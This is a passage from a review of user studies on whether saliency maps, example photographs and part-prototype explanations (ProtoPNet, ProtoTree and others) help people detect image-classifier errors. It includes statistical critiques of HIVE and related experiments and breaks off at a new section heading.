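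Davoodi and colleagues also object that HIVE assumes each part of an explanation is interpretable by itself, even though some prototypes point at irrelevant background. This hardly matters for the agreement task, because participants could distrust a prediction based on a patch of sky. If they didn't, the study still measured how such explanations affect people.

Their criticism of the patches is harder to answer. Kim and colleagues used the rectangles that ProtoPNet and ProtoTree draw by default, which can cover much more of the image than the region that activated the prototype. A rectangle may contain a bird's head when the network responded to the leaves beside it. The participant then compares two heads and accepts a match that the network did not make. Kim and colleagues had removed the activation maps, which would have exposed such cases, and their reasons for simplifying the display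 don't address this problem. They did test the patches as the networks' developers present them, so the result applies to ProtoPNet as published. People might have caught more errors if the same prototypes had been drawn better.

Davoodi and colleagues also object that HIVE sorts the prototypes by class and hides their activation values, which departs from how the model decides. The sorting matters little for ProtoPNet, whose class scores come almost entirely from each class's own prototypes, and Kim and colleagues reasonably thought it unrealistic to have people review 200 classes. The objection would be stronger for networks whose classes share prototypes. Davoodi and colleagues accept HIVE's tasks as adequate for ProtoTree, since the participants followed the same tree as the network.

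Kim and colleagues hid the network's scores because they wanted to learn which patches people find similar without seeing the network's ratings. That is a good reason in a study of similarity, but a weak one in a study of error detection, because a real user of ProtoPNet would see the scores. When Davoodi and colleagues displayed relative scores and class numbers in a test of their own, participants named ProtoPNet's prediction 96 per cent of the time, but a person can do that by reading the numbers without looking at the patches. Visible scores might help people notice a prediction based only on weak matches. They might equally lead people to accept a wrong prediction that has high scores, and push the false acceptance rate above 53.6 per cent.

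The comparison covers only two part-prototype networks, both from 2020 or earlier, and one dataset of birds. Researchers still borrow from it. *DisParQ* (2026) gave 120 people a task inspired by HIVE that measures how well they can predict a model's reasoning, and *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) included Grad-CAM in a pilot study with 33 people.

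## Other experiments on catching model errors with saliency maps, examples and prototypes

*HIVE* had no group that judged predictions without an explanation, so it could not separate the benefit of the explanation from the benefit of the prediction. A classifier that is usually right helps people just by giving its answer, so a large gain over unaided work is not evidence that an explanation helped. Measuring both benefits takes three conditions, in which people work unaided, see only the prediction, or see the prediction with its explanation. The difference in performance between the first two measures the value of the prediction, and the difference between the last two measures the value of the explanation.

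### Heatmaps compared with a confidence score alone

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, gave people almost the same job as *HIVE*'s agreement task and included the missing group. They recruited 320 lay people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Half of them judged ImageNet photographs and half judged photographs from Stanford Dogs, which covers 120 breeds. For each photograph, everyone saw a ResNet-34 network's label and confidence score and answered yes or no to whether the label was right.

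On each dataset, one group saw nothing more. Two groups saw saliency maps, one group from Grad-CAM and the other from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that most raise the class score. A fourth group saw a heatmap from a salient-object detector, which highlights the main object in a picture without using the classifier. The last group saw the three training photographs of the predicted class nearest to the test photograph in the network's feature space. Each group had at least 30 people. The table gives the percentage of labels each group judged correctly, with standard deviations between participants.

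| Shown with the label and confidence score | ImageNet | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 ± 8.3 | 61.7 ± 11.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 ± 8.1 | 60.6 ± 9.3 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 ± 6.9 | 56.7 ± 10.6 |
| Salient-object map | 72.1 ± 7.6 | 61.7 ± 10.9 |
| Three nearest training photographs | 76.1 ± 5.9 | 57.2 ± 10.6 |

Grad-CAM made practically no difference on either dataset. On ImageNet, its users did no better than people shown a heatmap unrelated to the classifier, so they seem to have learned little from the map beyond where the object was. People's accuracy was also only weakly correlated with how well a map covered the object (0.22 at most).

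The photographs were harder than a normal sample. The network had misclassified two-thirds of them. Half of these errors occurred because Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen had altered the pixels slightly to fool the network (adversarial images). A person who rejected every label would have scored about 67 per cent, more than any group achieved on the dog photographs.

Heatmaps looked more useful when Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen left out the adversarial images and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in ImageNet. A rule that accepts a label whenever the confidence score exceeds a threshold was then right 80.8 per cent of the time, compared with 84.8 per cent for people with only the confidence score and 88.8 per cent for the best heatmap group. The researchers attribute half of that group's eight-point gain over the rule to the heatmaps. But the heatmaps that gained six to eight points over the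 rule included the salient-object map, which does not explain the classifier, so the improvement does not depend on such an explanation. On the dog images, people with heatmaps or with only the confidence score did worse than the rule.

### Whole training photographs as explanations

The three nearest photographs are like simple prototypes, but they are whole pictures instead of parts, and the network does not use them to make its prediction. On ImageNet they raised accuracy by 3.6 points over the confidence score alone. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen report a significant advantage over Grad-CAM and the salient-object map, but not over the confidence score. On the dogs they lowered accuracy by 4.5 points compared with the confidence score alone, a significant difference.

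The reversal probably arose because some of the confused classes look more alike than others. When the network labelled a bee-eater "lorikeet", the explanation showed three lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacks. When it confused a Bernese mountain dog with a Gordon setter, the nearest photographs showed an almost identical dog, which would seem to a layperson to support the label. On the adversarial dog photographs, where every label was wrong, any explanation tended to make people accept the network's label more often.

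Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen repeated the ImageNet test with 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning and computer vision. The six who used nearest photographs judged 76.7 per cent of the labels correctly, and the five who used Grad-CAM 68.0 per cent. The researchers call the nearest photographs significantly more useful, but Welch's t test on the published means and standard deviations gives a p-value of about 0.09. They also chose people for each group who already knew its method, so the groups may have differed in other ways. No expert worked with the confidence score alone. The experts did not clearly outperform lay users, who had scored 76.1 per cent with nearest photographs and 72.6 per cent with Grad-CAM.

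In *Confident Teacher, Confident Student*, Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024) ran an experiment with all three conditions. They asked 1,200 people on Toloka, a crowdsourcing platform, to tell apart three easily confused species of wild bee. Each person classified ten photographs unaided, then ten with help from a ResNet-50, then another ten unaided. The help differed between six groups of 200. One group saw only the predicted species, another also saw the network's confidence, and the other four saw both plus an explanation.

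Accuracy rose in every group when the network helped, and it rose about as much in the control groups, which saw only the network's prediction, as in the groups that also saw an explanation. The gain therefore came from the prediction, which contradicts Chiaburu and colleagues' conclusion that explanations considerably improved performance. People also did not learn to recognise the bees, since they did no better on the last ten photographs than on the first ten.

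Chiaburu and colleagues found that the explanations made a difference when the network was wrong. They measured how often people gave the same wrong answer as the network.

| Shown to the group | Agreement with wrong predictions (%) |
|---|---|
| Prediction only | 47.3 |
| Prediction and confidence | 52.3 |
| The same, with concept patches (CoProNN) | 47.7 |
| The same, with concept patches (TCAV) | 45.3 |
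| The same, with three training photographs (Gradient Similarity) | 63.0 |
| The same, with three training photographs (Representer Points) | 69.1 |

The concept patches show typical visual features, marked green if they counted as relevant to the prediction and red if not. They barely changed how often people followed the model's wrong predictions. The training photographs raised this rate by 11 to 17 percentage points compared with showing only the prediction and its confidence. The researchers report no significance test for these rates, and the errors come from a pool of only 45 photographs. But all six groups drew on the same pool, so a few unusually misleading bee photographs would not by themselves explain the gap.

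Nearest photographs are persuasive because the method searches the predicted class for the pictures that most resemble the test photograph, and a class with a few hundred members usually contains something similar even when the label is wrong. Ordinary photographs of a species are less biased in this way because nobody selected them to match the test bird.

### Matching patches on bird photographs

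In principle, pointing to parts should reduce this problem, since two birds can look alike overall but differ at the wing bar. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, tested such explanations on ImageNet and CUB. Their two classifiers, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, first shortlist the 50 training photographs whose overall features are closest to those of the new photograph. They then re-rank the shortlist by how well the five best pairs of patches match, and predict the most common class among the top 20. The two classifiers differ in how they pair the patches.

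The explanation displays up to five training photographs of the predicted class, with boxes around the matched patches. As in ProtoPNet, these matches help determine the prediction. But the training patches change with each test photograph, whereas ProtoPNet compares every photograph with the same learned prototypes.

About 60 lay people used each display on each dataset. They had to get a perfect score on a short qualifying test, so they were probably more attentive than an average crowd worker. Everyone saw the predicted label and a confidence score, and half of the predictions were wrong. Before each CUB question, they also saw six photographs of the predicted species. One group got no explanation, and another saw the nearest neighbours used by a classifier that compares whole images (kNN).

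The next table shows the results on CUB. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen published the overall accuracies and most of the acceptance rates. The other two, the share of correct predictions accepted with kNN and the share of incorrect predictions accepted with EMD-Corr, follow from the overall accuracy. The last column is the sensitivity index $d'$, calculated from the group rates as for *HIVE*.

| Display | Judged correctly (%) | Right predictions accepted (%) | Wrong predictions accepted (%) | d′ |
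|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 65.5 | 89.9 | 58.8 | 1.05 |
| Whole-image neighbours (kNN) | 64.8 | 96.3 | 66.8 | 1.35 |
| Patch matches (EMD-Corr) | 67.6 | 84.9 | 49.7 | 1.04 |
| Patch matches (CHM-Corr) | 69.7 | 86.0 | 46.6 | 1.17 |

Both patch displays gave significantly higher accuracy than the others. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen conclude that their explanations help people reject wrong predictions, and the acceptance rates support this. But people who saw patch matches also rejected more of the right predictions, and their $d'$ is close to that of people who saw no explanation. Most of the gain in accuracy seems to come from people being stricter, which helps when half of the predictions are wrong.

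With a more realistic share of errors, the ranking changes. If a classifier were 85 per cent accurate and people kept the same acceptance rates, CHM-Corr users would catch 8 of the 15 errors in every 100 predictions and reject 12 correct predictions. Users of whole-image neighbours would catch 5 errors and reject 3 correct predictions. They would judge about 87 predictions correctly, compared with 81 for CHM-Corr users and 85 for someone who accepted everything. CHM-Corr would still be the better choice if missing an error did much more harm than making an unnecessary check.

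The group without an explanation judged a different classifier, an ordinary ResNet-50, and so saw different errors and a different kind of confidence score. A cleaner test kept the classifier and the neighbours the same but hid the boxes around the patches. On CUB, accuracy fell from 69.7 to 65.7 per cent for CHM-Corr and from 67.6 to 64.1 per cent for EMD-Corr. Both differences were significant, so showing people which parts matched did affect their judgement. The researchers suspect that boxes on background or uninformative patches made people doubt the prediction. If so, a display that exposes bad matches can help, which is relevant to Davoodi and colleagues' objection that *HIVE*'s rectangles could hide bad matches.

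On ImageNet the boxes had no significant effect. The group without an explanation was the most accurate, at 81.6 per cent, compared with 75.8 to 78.9 per cent for the others. Again, this may be because that group's classifier made more obvious mistakes.

Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen also tested letting the classifier decide the cases where it is confident and people decide the rest. On ImageNet, where the objects are familiar, this gained 2.5 points over the classifier alone, both with CHM-Corr and with no explanation, so the explanations contributed little. On CUB, the average gain across four classifiers was 0.02 points.

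### Predicting what a model will do

A person who understands a classifier should be able to predict its output, including its mistakes. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested this with 1,150 people on Mechanical Turk. Participants studied photographs with the model's predictions and, in most groups, a saliency map. They then predicted the model's output for new photographs without maps, so a map could not give the answer away. Each of the three rounds had five training photographs and seven test photographs. One group trained without maps, and another with maps that highlighted visually striking regions and had no connection to the model.

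To study model failures, the researchers chose two ImageNet classes that a ResNet-50 often confuses, kit fox and red fox, and ensured that half of the model's predictions were wrong. People who had trained without maps correctly predicted 58.8, 62.2 and 58.8 per cent of the model's outputs in the three rounds. Those who had trained with Grad-CAM correctly predicted 54.4, 52.5 and 54.1 per cent. None of the six saliency methods produced a significant improvement.

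Saliency maps did help with two families of leaves that laypeople cannot easily distinguish. Plain-gradient maps raised baseline accuracy from 70.1, 76.8 and 78.6 per cent to 83.2, 88.7 and 82.4 per cent. Grad-CAM did not significantly improve accuracy here, but it was the best method in another test, where a network recognised wolves and huskies by the background. The maps unrelated to the model slightly lowered accuracy in the fox and husky tests and slightly raised it in the leaf test, so having something extra to look at doesn't explain the gains.

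Colin and colleagues attribute this failure to a limitation of the maps, which mark a region but do not show what the network detected there. Selvaraju and colleagues had acknowledged the same limitation with their tiger cat example. In support of their explanation, Colin and colleagues found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. They tested only three pairs of classes, so this pattern could reflect some other difference between the datasets, but it fits the results on dog breeds, where heatmaps also failed.

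Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen cite the study by Colin and colleagues among the evidence that prototypes beat heatmaps, but that study compares only saliency methods.

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested prototypes on film reviews and census records. Their model compares a whole review or record with stored examples and predicts the class of the closest one. The explanation shows this example, the class score and the words or fields that contributed most to the match. The participants were 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics. Together they took 39 tests, which covered five explanation methods and both kinds of data.

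In one task, forward simulation, participants studied examples of the model's behaviour and then predicted its output for new cases. They did this first without explanations, then again after seeing explanations of the same examples. Their accuracy was 2.6 points lower with prototypes (p = 0.57). In the other task, counterfactual simulation, participants saw a case, the model's output and the explanation, then predicted the output for an edited version of the case. Prototypes raised accuracy by 9.5 points from a baseline of 63.1 per cent (p = 0.03).

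Only the counterfactual result favours prototypes, and it is weak evidence. Hase and Bansal compared five methods on two tasks, and a p-value of 0.03 would not be significant after correcting for ten comparisons. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 1 to 18 points, and each combination of method and data had only about four tests on average. Everyone also worked without explanations first, so practice could account for part of any gain, as Colin and colleagues point out in criticising this order. Even if the effect is real, it would show only that prototypes help people predict the result of an edit, which is useful for probing a model but different from noticing that a prediction is wrong.

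*Proto-lm* (2023) applied prototypes to a language model and asked annotators to reproduce its decisions on two text tasks. Annotators who saw the relevant prototypes did better than those who saw randomly chosen ones. But they could see the prototypes while answering, so if most of the prototypes came from the predicted class, annotators could infer the decision without understanding how the model reached it. Hase and Bansal designed their tests to prevent this.

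A more recent paper, *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026), asked people to predict when a program that drives a car in a simple racing game would fail. The paper's method picks one typical game situation as a prototype for each action, such as braking or turning left. One group of 25 people saw the prototypes, and another group of 25 read that no explanation was available. Both groups then judged from a picture whether the car would drive safely. The car was safe in the ten scenarios from the normal game but failed in the ten from a modified game with new road types and red obstacles.

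Both groups gave similar ratings to the safe scenarios. The group with prototypes rated the failures as less safe than the other group did, which was closer to the truth. Vamshi and Yang plot the ratings and describe the difference without a significance test.

Two features of the design could have produced the difference even if participants gained no insight into the program. The prototypes showed what the normal game looks like, so anyone who had seen them could recognise an unfamiliar road or obstacle. A few ordinary screenshots might have worked as well. The other group also read that the car had learned from "millions of simulations", which may have encouraged them to trust it. The study makes it plausible that examples help people notice when a model is outside its usual conditions, but it offers less support for the idea that examples reveal how the model reasons.

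### Studies with clinicians

Medical staff have knowledge that lay participants lack, so they might be able to use an explanation to challenge a prediction. Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* with six radiologists at the University Hospital of Ulm, four of whom had more than nine years of experience. The radiologists judged whether 36 lung nodules were malignant, with help from a network called Proto-Caps. The network scores attributes that radiologists also use, such as how round or spiky a nodule is, and finds an example nodule for each attribute. Each prototype is therefore an example of a named feature that people chose in advance.

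The radiologists saw only the malignancy prediction for 12 nodules, the prediction and attribute scores for another 12, and the prediction, scores and prototypes for another 12. Half of the predictions in each set were wrong. When the network was right, the radiologists were most accurate if they saw both scores and prototypes. When it was wrong, they were least accurate if they saw both, and scores alone made little difference. Their confidence in wrong predictions also tended to rise as they saw more of the explanation.

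This pattern resembles the bee experiment, but the evidence is weak. Each combination of display and correctness has only 36 judgements, from six radiologists judging six nodules, and Gallée and colleagues report no significance tests. The three displays also came with different nodules, so some sets may have been harder. The radiologists saw flat images instead of the adjustable 3D scans they normally use, which may have made them rely more on the network. The study had no unaided condition, so it cannot measure the value of the advice itself.

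The harm from explaining wrong predictions does not necessarily outweigh the benefit from explaining right ones. Proto-Caps has a reported accuracy of 93 per cent, so errors would be much rarer in practice than in the test. Whether the explanations are worthwhile then depends on how harmful a missed cancer or an unnecessary follow-up is. Five of the six radiologists found the attribute scores helpful for judging malignancy, and three found the prototypes helpful.

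The largest gain in any of these experiments is in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022), later published in *NEJM AI*. Eight people with medical backgrounds, none of them EEG experts, sorted 100 recordings of brain activity into six types of pattern, once with help from a prototype network and once without, two weeks apart and in random order. Accuracy was 47 per cent without the network and 71 per cent with it, and every participant improved significantly.

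The help consisted of a bar chart of the network's probability for each class and one similar recording from its prototypes. No participant saw the bar chart alone, so the study could not measure how much the prototype added. A participant could have gained the full 24 points by choosing the class with the tallest bar. With the help, participants also agreed with one another more often, on 62 per cent of recordings instead of 47, as one would expect if they were all following the same advice. They took longer, 32 seconds per decision instead of 25, so they may have examined the prototype as well.

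Barnett and colleagues chose recordings on which experts largely agreed, so their result shows that the system helps non-experts with fairly clear cases. It is good evidence for the system as a whole, which may be what matters to a hospital. But it is much weaker evidence on whether prototypes help people catch errors than the bee experiment, which found that advice helped people and that explanations added no further gain.

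### Where the results agree with HIVE and where they conflict

Other experiments support the poor results for Grad-CAM in *HIVE*. Adding its maps to a confidence score did not help people judge dog breeds, and the maps did not help them predict which foxes a network would confuse. People also accepted many wrong predictions in the other experiments. On CUB, they accepted 47 to 67 per cent of them in the study by Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, close to the 54 to 67 per cent in *HIVE*. Hase and Bansal found that people's ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped them. Similarly, *HIVE*'s participants felt they understood methods that had barely helped them.

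Experiments in which people saw a prediction without an explanation cast doubt on Kim and colleagues' view that confirmation bias caused the high acceptance rates in *HIVE*. These people accepted 59 per cent of the wrong predictions on CUB and followed about half of the wrong ones on the bees. Much of the misplaced trust is present before people see an explanation. Explanations can increase it, as the training photographs did with the bees, but the concept patches in the same experiment did not.

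The results on example photographs seem to conflict more directly. In *HIVE*, three photographs of the predicted species made Grad-CAM users better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. In the dog and bee experiments, training photographs led people to accept more errors or judge less accurately. The results may differ because *HIVE*'s Grad-CAM users had seen no other picture of the species, whereas the dog and bee participants had already seen typical examples of each class. Their extra photographs were also selected by a method for similarity to the test image.

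The experiment with matching patches is the closest comparison for part prototypes. Its participants accepted fewer wrong predictions but also fewer right ones. In *HIVE*, ProtoPNet users likewise accepted fewer of both than Grad-CAM users who had example photographs. Both results suggest that comparing parts makes people less willing to accept predictions, with little sign that it helps them tell right predictions from wrong ones. None of these experiments compared people who saw ProtoPNet's patches with people who saw only its predictions, so the size of any benefit from the patches themselves is unknown.

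## Whether people see the similarity that a prototype network computes

People may see more or less similarity between two patches than the network's score implies. This difference is the similarity gap. If the gap is wide, the patches give people a poor idea of why the network scored a match highly.

Researchers have asked people three kinds of question about prototypes. They have asked whether people like a prototype, for instance whether it shows a part they would accept as a reason to call the picture a bird. They have asked about consistency, meaning whether a prototype and the regions it matches look alike. They have also asked people to predict which region of a new picture a prototype will match.

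Only the ability to predict what a prototype will match bears directly on debugging. An auditor who decides that a prototype detects heads is predicting how the network will behave on other pictures. If the prediction is wrong, the auditor may overlook a confounder or remove a harmless prototype. Auditors can make this mistake even when they like the prototype and its patches look consistent. For example, ten patches may all show a head against the sea, and the prototype may be responding to the sea.

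### The similarity ratings in *HIVE*

People who worked with ProtoPNet or ProtoTree rated the similarity of every pair of patches from 1 (not similar) to 4 (similar) without seeing the network's scores. This let Kim and colleagues compare people's ratings with those scores.

For ProtoTree, the Pearson correlation between ratings and scores was 0.06, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect increasing linear relation. The scores therefore account for less than half a per cent of the variation in the ratings.

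Careless rating probably can't explain a correlation as low as 0.06. Random noise would reduce a true correlation of 0.5 to that level only if it made up almost 99 per cent of the variation in the ratings. But the ratings followed people's decisions to some extent, averaging 2.4 when people accepted the prediction and 2.0 when they rejected it. Some of the gap may still come from the display, where the rectangles were too broad.

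The ProtoPNet result is harder to interpret. The network's scores are not on the same scale for every image, so Kim and colleagues used Spearman's coefficient, which compares only the order of the values. The coefficient was −0.25 in the distinction task (p = 0.49) and −0.52 in the agreement task (p = 0.12).

A negative coefficient here indicates agreement between people and the network, and both coefficients are negative. The supplementary material for *HIVE* describes the gap as the lack of a significant negative correlation. This makes sense if the network's values are ranks, with 1 for the best match, because people's ratings should then fall as the rank number rises.

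Neither is statistically significant, but the published p-values imply that the test had very little data. The usual test for a rank correlation $\rho$ over $n$ data points computes

$$t=\rho\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-\rho^2}}$$

and looks up $t$ in the t distribution with $n-2$ degrees of freedom. Ten data points give p-values of 0.49 and 0.12, exactly as published. Nine would give 0.52 and 0.15, and eleven would give 0.46 and 0.10. The ten points are probably the ten ranks, each paired with an average rating, because ProtoPNet starts out with ten prototypes per species.

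With ten points, a correlation must be stronger than roughly ±0.65 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. If the true correlation were −0.5, the test would miss it about 70 per cent of the time. The approximate 95 per cent confidence intervals run from −0.76 to 0.45 for the distinction task and from −0.87 to 0.16 for the agreement task. Kim and colleagues conclude that there is a gap for both networks, but for ProtoPNet their data establish neither agreement nor its absence.

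If the ten points were averages, even a significant result would have been weak evidence about individual matches, because averaging cancels out disagreements about particular pairs. A person who checks a prediction has to judge individual pairs.

ProtoPNet users gave higher similarity ratings to the prototypes of classes they judged correct (2.9 on average) than to those of classes they judged incorrect (2.0 or 2.1, depending on the task). Kim and colleagues infer that participants understood how the model reasons. Even for the classes people chose, the average rating was slightly below "somewhat similar".

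If people's similarity ratings agreed more closely with the network's, they would not necessarily catch more of its errors, because a strong but mistaken match would convince them too. Seeing less similarity than the network would help if it happened mainly when the network was wrong. The published averages don't show whether it did, because they group the ratings by what people decided rather than by whether the network was right.

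### Seven methods and three questions

Davoodi and colleagues ran a larger set of experiments to address what they saw as flaws in *HIVE*. They tested six part-prototype methods, all with a ResNet-18 as the underlying network:

- ProtoPNet and ProtoTree.
- Deformable ProtoPNet, in which the pieces of a prototype can shift relative to one another.
- SPARROW, which adds training penalties meant to make prototypes distinct and narrow in scope.
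- TesNet, which makes the prototypes within a class point in perpendicular directions in feature space.
- ProtoPool, in which classes share a common pool of prototypes.

For comparison they added ACE, an unsupervised method that makes no predictions. It cuts pictures into segments and groups those that an ordinary classifier represents similarly. The photographs came from CUB, from a set of 196 car models and from seven ImageNet groups of cats, dogs, foxes and wolves.

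The participants were Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who had to pass a qualifying test for each main task. They saw an outline around the area where the activation exceeded 70 per cent, instead of ProtoPNet's rectangles.

In one experiment, people saw two prototypes from different methods and picked the better one. In a second version, they could also answer "both" or "none". Another experiment used the same two formats, but people compared matches, each consisting of a prototype and the region it matched in another picture. In the last experiment, people had to name the class that the network had predicted. The table gives the results in per cent, pooled over the three datasets.

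| Method | Prototype preferred | Prototype acceptable | Match preferred | Match similar | Predicted class named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 73.3 | 95.2 | 71.9 | 43.0 | 92.9 |
| ProtoTree | 63.6 | 89.6 | 51.9 | 35.0 | not run |
| ProtoPNet | 51.7 | 65.5 | 64.5 | 40.4 | 96.0 |
| ProtoPool | 47.4 | 61.1 | 48.3 | 31.7 | 48.8 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 38.0 | 60.3 | 46.1 | 35.0 | 89.9 |
| ACE | 37.6 | 53.3 | 22.6 | 30.6 | not run |
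| SPARROW | 38.7 | 51.8 | 43.9 | 36.7 | 85.4 |

Davoodi and colleagues call the first property interpretability, but their question comes closer to measuring whether people approve of a prototype. They told participants that a good patch contains identifying parts of the subject and nothing else, and asked them to consider how far they would agree with someone who pointed to the patch as the reason for calling the picture a bird. A clear picture of open sea fails this test, although anyone can recognise it. For an auditor, such a prototype would be among the most informative in the network, because it clearly shows a confounder. TesNet's score of 95 per cent suggests that its prototypes mostly lie on the subject, but a low score can mean either that people cannot tell what a prototype shows or that they can tell and disapprove.

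Every method did poorly in the match experiment, which measures consistency. People called only 31 to 43 per cent of the matches similar, depending on the method, even though Davoodi and colleagues had selected the prototypes that mattered most to each classification. A method with clear prototypes can still produce unconvincing matches. People accepted nine out of ten ProtoTree prototypes but only about a third of its matches, so an auditor who looked only at the prototypes would get too favourable an impression.

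These percentages may understate how many matches people found similar. The instructions asked for the closer of the two matches and allowed "both" if both were similar. Someone who found both similar but one clearly closer could reasonably have picked just that one, and the other would then have counted as dissimilar. Even so, the average over the seven methods is 36 per cent, so people must have answered "none" in at least 28 per cent of the comparisons. The true share of similar matches therefore lies between 36 and 72 per cent.

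The ranking of the methods is less certain than the finding that people generally saw little similarity. In the version with four options, each method appeared in about 570 of the 1,984 comparisons, so the margin of error is around four points, which is too wide to separate TesNet from ProtoPNet. The results of the two versions are also hard to reconcile in places. When people had to choose, they preferred ProtoPNet's match to ACE's 87 per cent of the time. With the extra options and new pictures, they called ProtoPNet's match similar in 31 per cent of these pairings and ACE's in 29 per cent.

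There are other reasons not to apply the exact figures to a well-trained bird classifier. Davoodi and colleagues required only 70 per cent accuracy on birds and cars, and ProtoPool fell short of that on cars. The published rates also combine matches that led to right predictions with matches that led to wrong ones. A person who says a match looks dissimilar when it led to a wrong prediction has noticed something useful, and this should not count against the method.

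Davoodi and colleagues attribute the gap to the training objective, which only requires a picture to be closer to a prototype of its own class than to those of other classes. This can be true even when the two patches look nothing alike. While preparing the experiments, they found that TesNet could reach about 88 per cent accuracy on the cats and dogs with one prototype per class, seven in all, even though the matches looked very dissimilar. With so few prototypes to choose from, a loose match is enough to pick the right class.

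One suggestion is to look at a prediction's top prototypes together, since the others may explain a decision when the first does not. This suits networks that spread the evidence over several prototypes. In ProtoPNet, one close match can outweigh many weak ones, so the remaining patches may look sensible even if they did not determine the prediction.

In the last experiment, people saw the ten prototypes with the highest activation, each labelled with a class number and a relative confidence level. People could read the answer off these labels, so the high scores for TesNet, Deformable ProtoPNet and SPARROW are open to the same objection as ProtoPNet's 96 per cent.

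With less helpful labels, the figure for ProtoPool was 49 per cent. Its prototypes belong to several classes, so each came with three class numbers. Ten prototypes also represent this network badly. On CUB, keeping only the top ten preserved 12 per cent of its original predictions, and keeping 100 of its 202 preserved 39 per cent. Davoodi and colleagues tested people only on the easier cases, the pictures for which the top ten had reproduced the prediction.

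### Guessing a class from its prototypes

In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022) used a simpler test, which they compare to the game "Guess Who?". They showed 15 people the prototypes of ten everyday ImageNet classes and asked them to name each class. People were right 98 per cent of the time with ProtoPNet's prototypes and 55 per cent with ProtoTree's.

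The difference follows from how the two networks store their prototypes. Every ProtoPNet prototype comes from a training picture of its own class, and some of the patches for "snowmobile" show the entire vehicle. Anyone who sees those patches can name the class, even if the network responded to the snow. A ProtoTree path also contains prototypes from other classes, because the early forks sort pictures into broad groups. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues note that the prototypes on the snowmobile path suggest an aeroplane until the last one, which shows snow.

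Naming the class therefore measures how much people can tell from a patch about the photograph it came from, not whether they can predict where the prototype will match. When the researchers inspected ProtoPNet, they found a prototype showing skis that matched wheels, tracks and entire vehicles in test pictures. A person could name the class correctly from this prototype and still be wrong about what it detects.

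The participants also judged whether each prototype was useful for identifying its class, which measures whether they liked the prototype. Only 27 per cent of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20 per cent of ProtoTree's counted as totally useful. People could name nearly every ProtoPNet class despite reservations about most of its prototypes, presumably because a few good patches per class were enough.

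### Splitting prototypes that mix two concepts

A prototype is hard to interpret when its best matches show two different things, such as heads in some pictures and wings in others. *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) introduced YoursProtoP, a procedure that lets a person split such a prototype in two.

YoursProtoP builds on PIP-Net, a part-prototype network that uses a softmax at each image location to give every prototype a share, with the shares adding up to 1. The network then multiplies each prototype's highest share anywhere in the image by non-negative class weights. A prototype's explanation consists of the ten training patches that activate it most.

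To split a prototype, the program first copies it together with its class weights. The person then sorts the patches into concept A, concept B or "something else". The program adds a reference set of patches that strongly activate other prototypes. It freezes the rest of the network and trains the original prototype, with share $p_A$, and the copy, with share $p_B$, using this loss for each patch:

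$$\ell=\begin{cases}-\log p_A & \text{for a patch of concept A}\\ -\log p_B & \text{for a patch of concept B}\\ 2\,[\,h(p_A)+h(p_B)\,] & \text{for a reference patch}\end{cases}$$

$$h(p)=\max\{0,\,-\log(1-p)-0.1\}$$

Suppose the original prototype had a share of 0.9 on a patch that shows a wing. Right after copying, the two identical prototypes each have a share of about 0.47. If wings are concept B, training raises $p_B$ towards 1, which forces $p_A$ down because the shares must add up to 1. The reference patches keep both prototypes from spreading to other parts of the bird. The penalty for these patches disappears once a share drops below about 0.095. Finally, the program resets the class weights of the two prototypes and trains them for one more pass through the data.

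Michalski and colleagues also wrote a program that finds candidates, so people do not have to search through hundreds of prototypes. For each prototype, it links patches with similar feature vectors and looks for separate groups in which every patch is linked to every other. It ranks the prototypes by how far apart their groups are, with the furthest apart first.

Fifty-four people recruited through Prolific tried the procedure, 18 on each of three datasets. Each saw the ten prototypes the program ranked as most mixed. They said whether each prototype was inconsistent and, if so, sorted its patches and then judged whether the two new prototypes were more consistent than the old one.

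| Dataset | Called inconsistent (%) | Called more consistent after the split (%) | Agreement on sorting between people (%) | Agreement on sorting with the program (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 91.7 ± 9.0 | 88.3 ± 6.9 | 89 | 92 |
| Cars | 86.1 ± 5.9 | 84.2 ± 4.4 | 87 | 78 |
| Cats and dogs | 70.6 ± 24.6 | 80.4 ± 15.7 | 50 | 54 |

Participants saw only the ten worst candidates, so the first column does not describe PIP-Net's prototypes in general. It does show that the program finds prototypes that people also consider mixed, at least for birds and cars. For cats and dogs, people often disagreed on how to sort the patches, possibly because some of those prototypes contained more than two concepts.

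The improvement after the split is plausible but not surprising, because people compared the result with a prototype they had just called inconsistent and knew that their own sorting had guided the change. No group judged a random split or one based on someone else's sorting, so the improvement could reflect better prototypes or people's satisfaction with their own work. CUB's part labels provide some independent support for better prototypes. The share of a prototype's patches that show its most common part rose from 0.84 to 0.90 after the splits, while accuracy stayed at 84.3 per cent. On an artificial bird dataset, however, accuracy fell as the number of splits grew.

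This study measures consistency through people's judgements of patches that the network selected. Participants did not have to predict where a new prototype would respond. Splitting a prototype could still be a useful step before a repair. If one prototype responds to both heads and open sea, removing it also removes the evidence from heads. After it is split into two, a person can remove only the one that responds to sea.

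### Predicting the match in a new picture

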